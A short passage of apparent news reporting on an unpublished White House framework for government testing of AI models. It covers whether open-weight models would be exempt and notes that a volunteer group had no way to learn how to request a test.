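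The exemption may not have lasted, because a day after the first reports another outlet wrote that the administration was considering including open weights. The White House had not published the framework, and only the leaders of a few large AI companies had seen it, so a volunteer group that wanted the government to test its model could not have looked up how to request a test.
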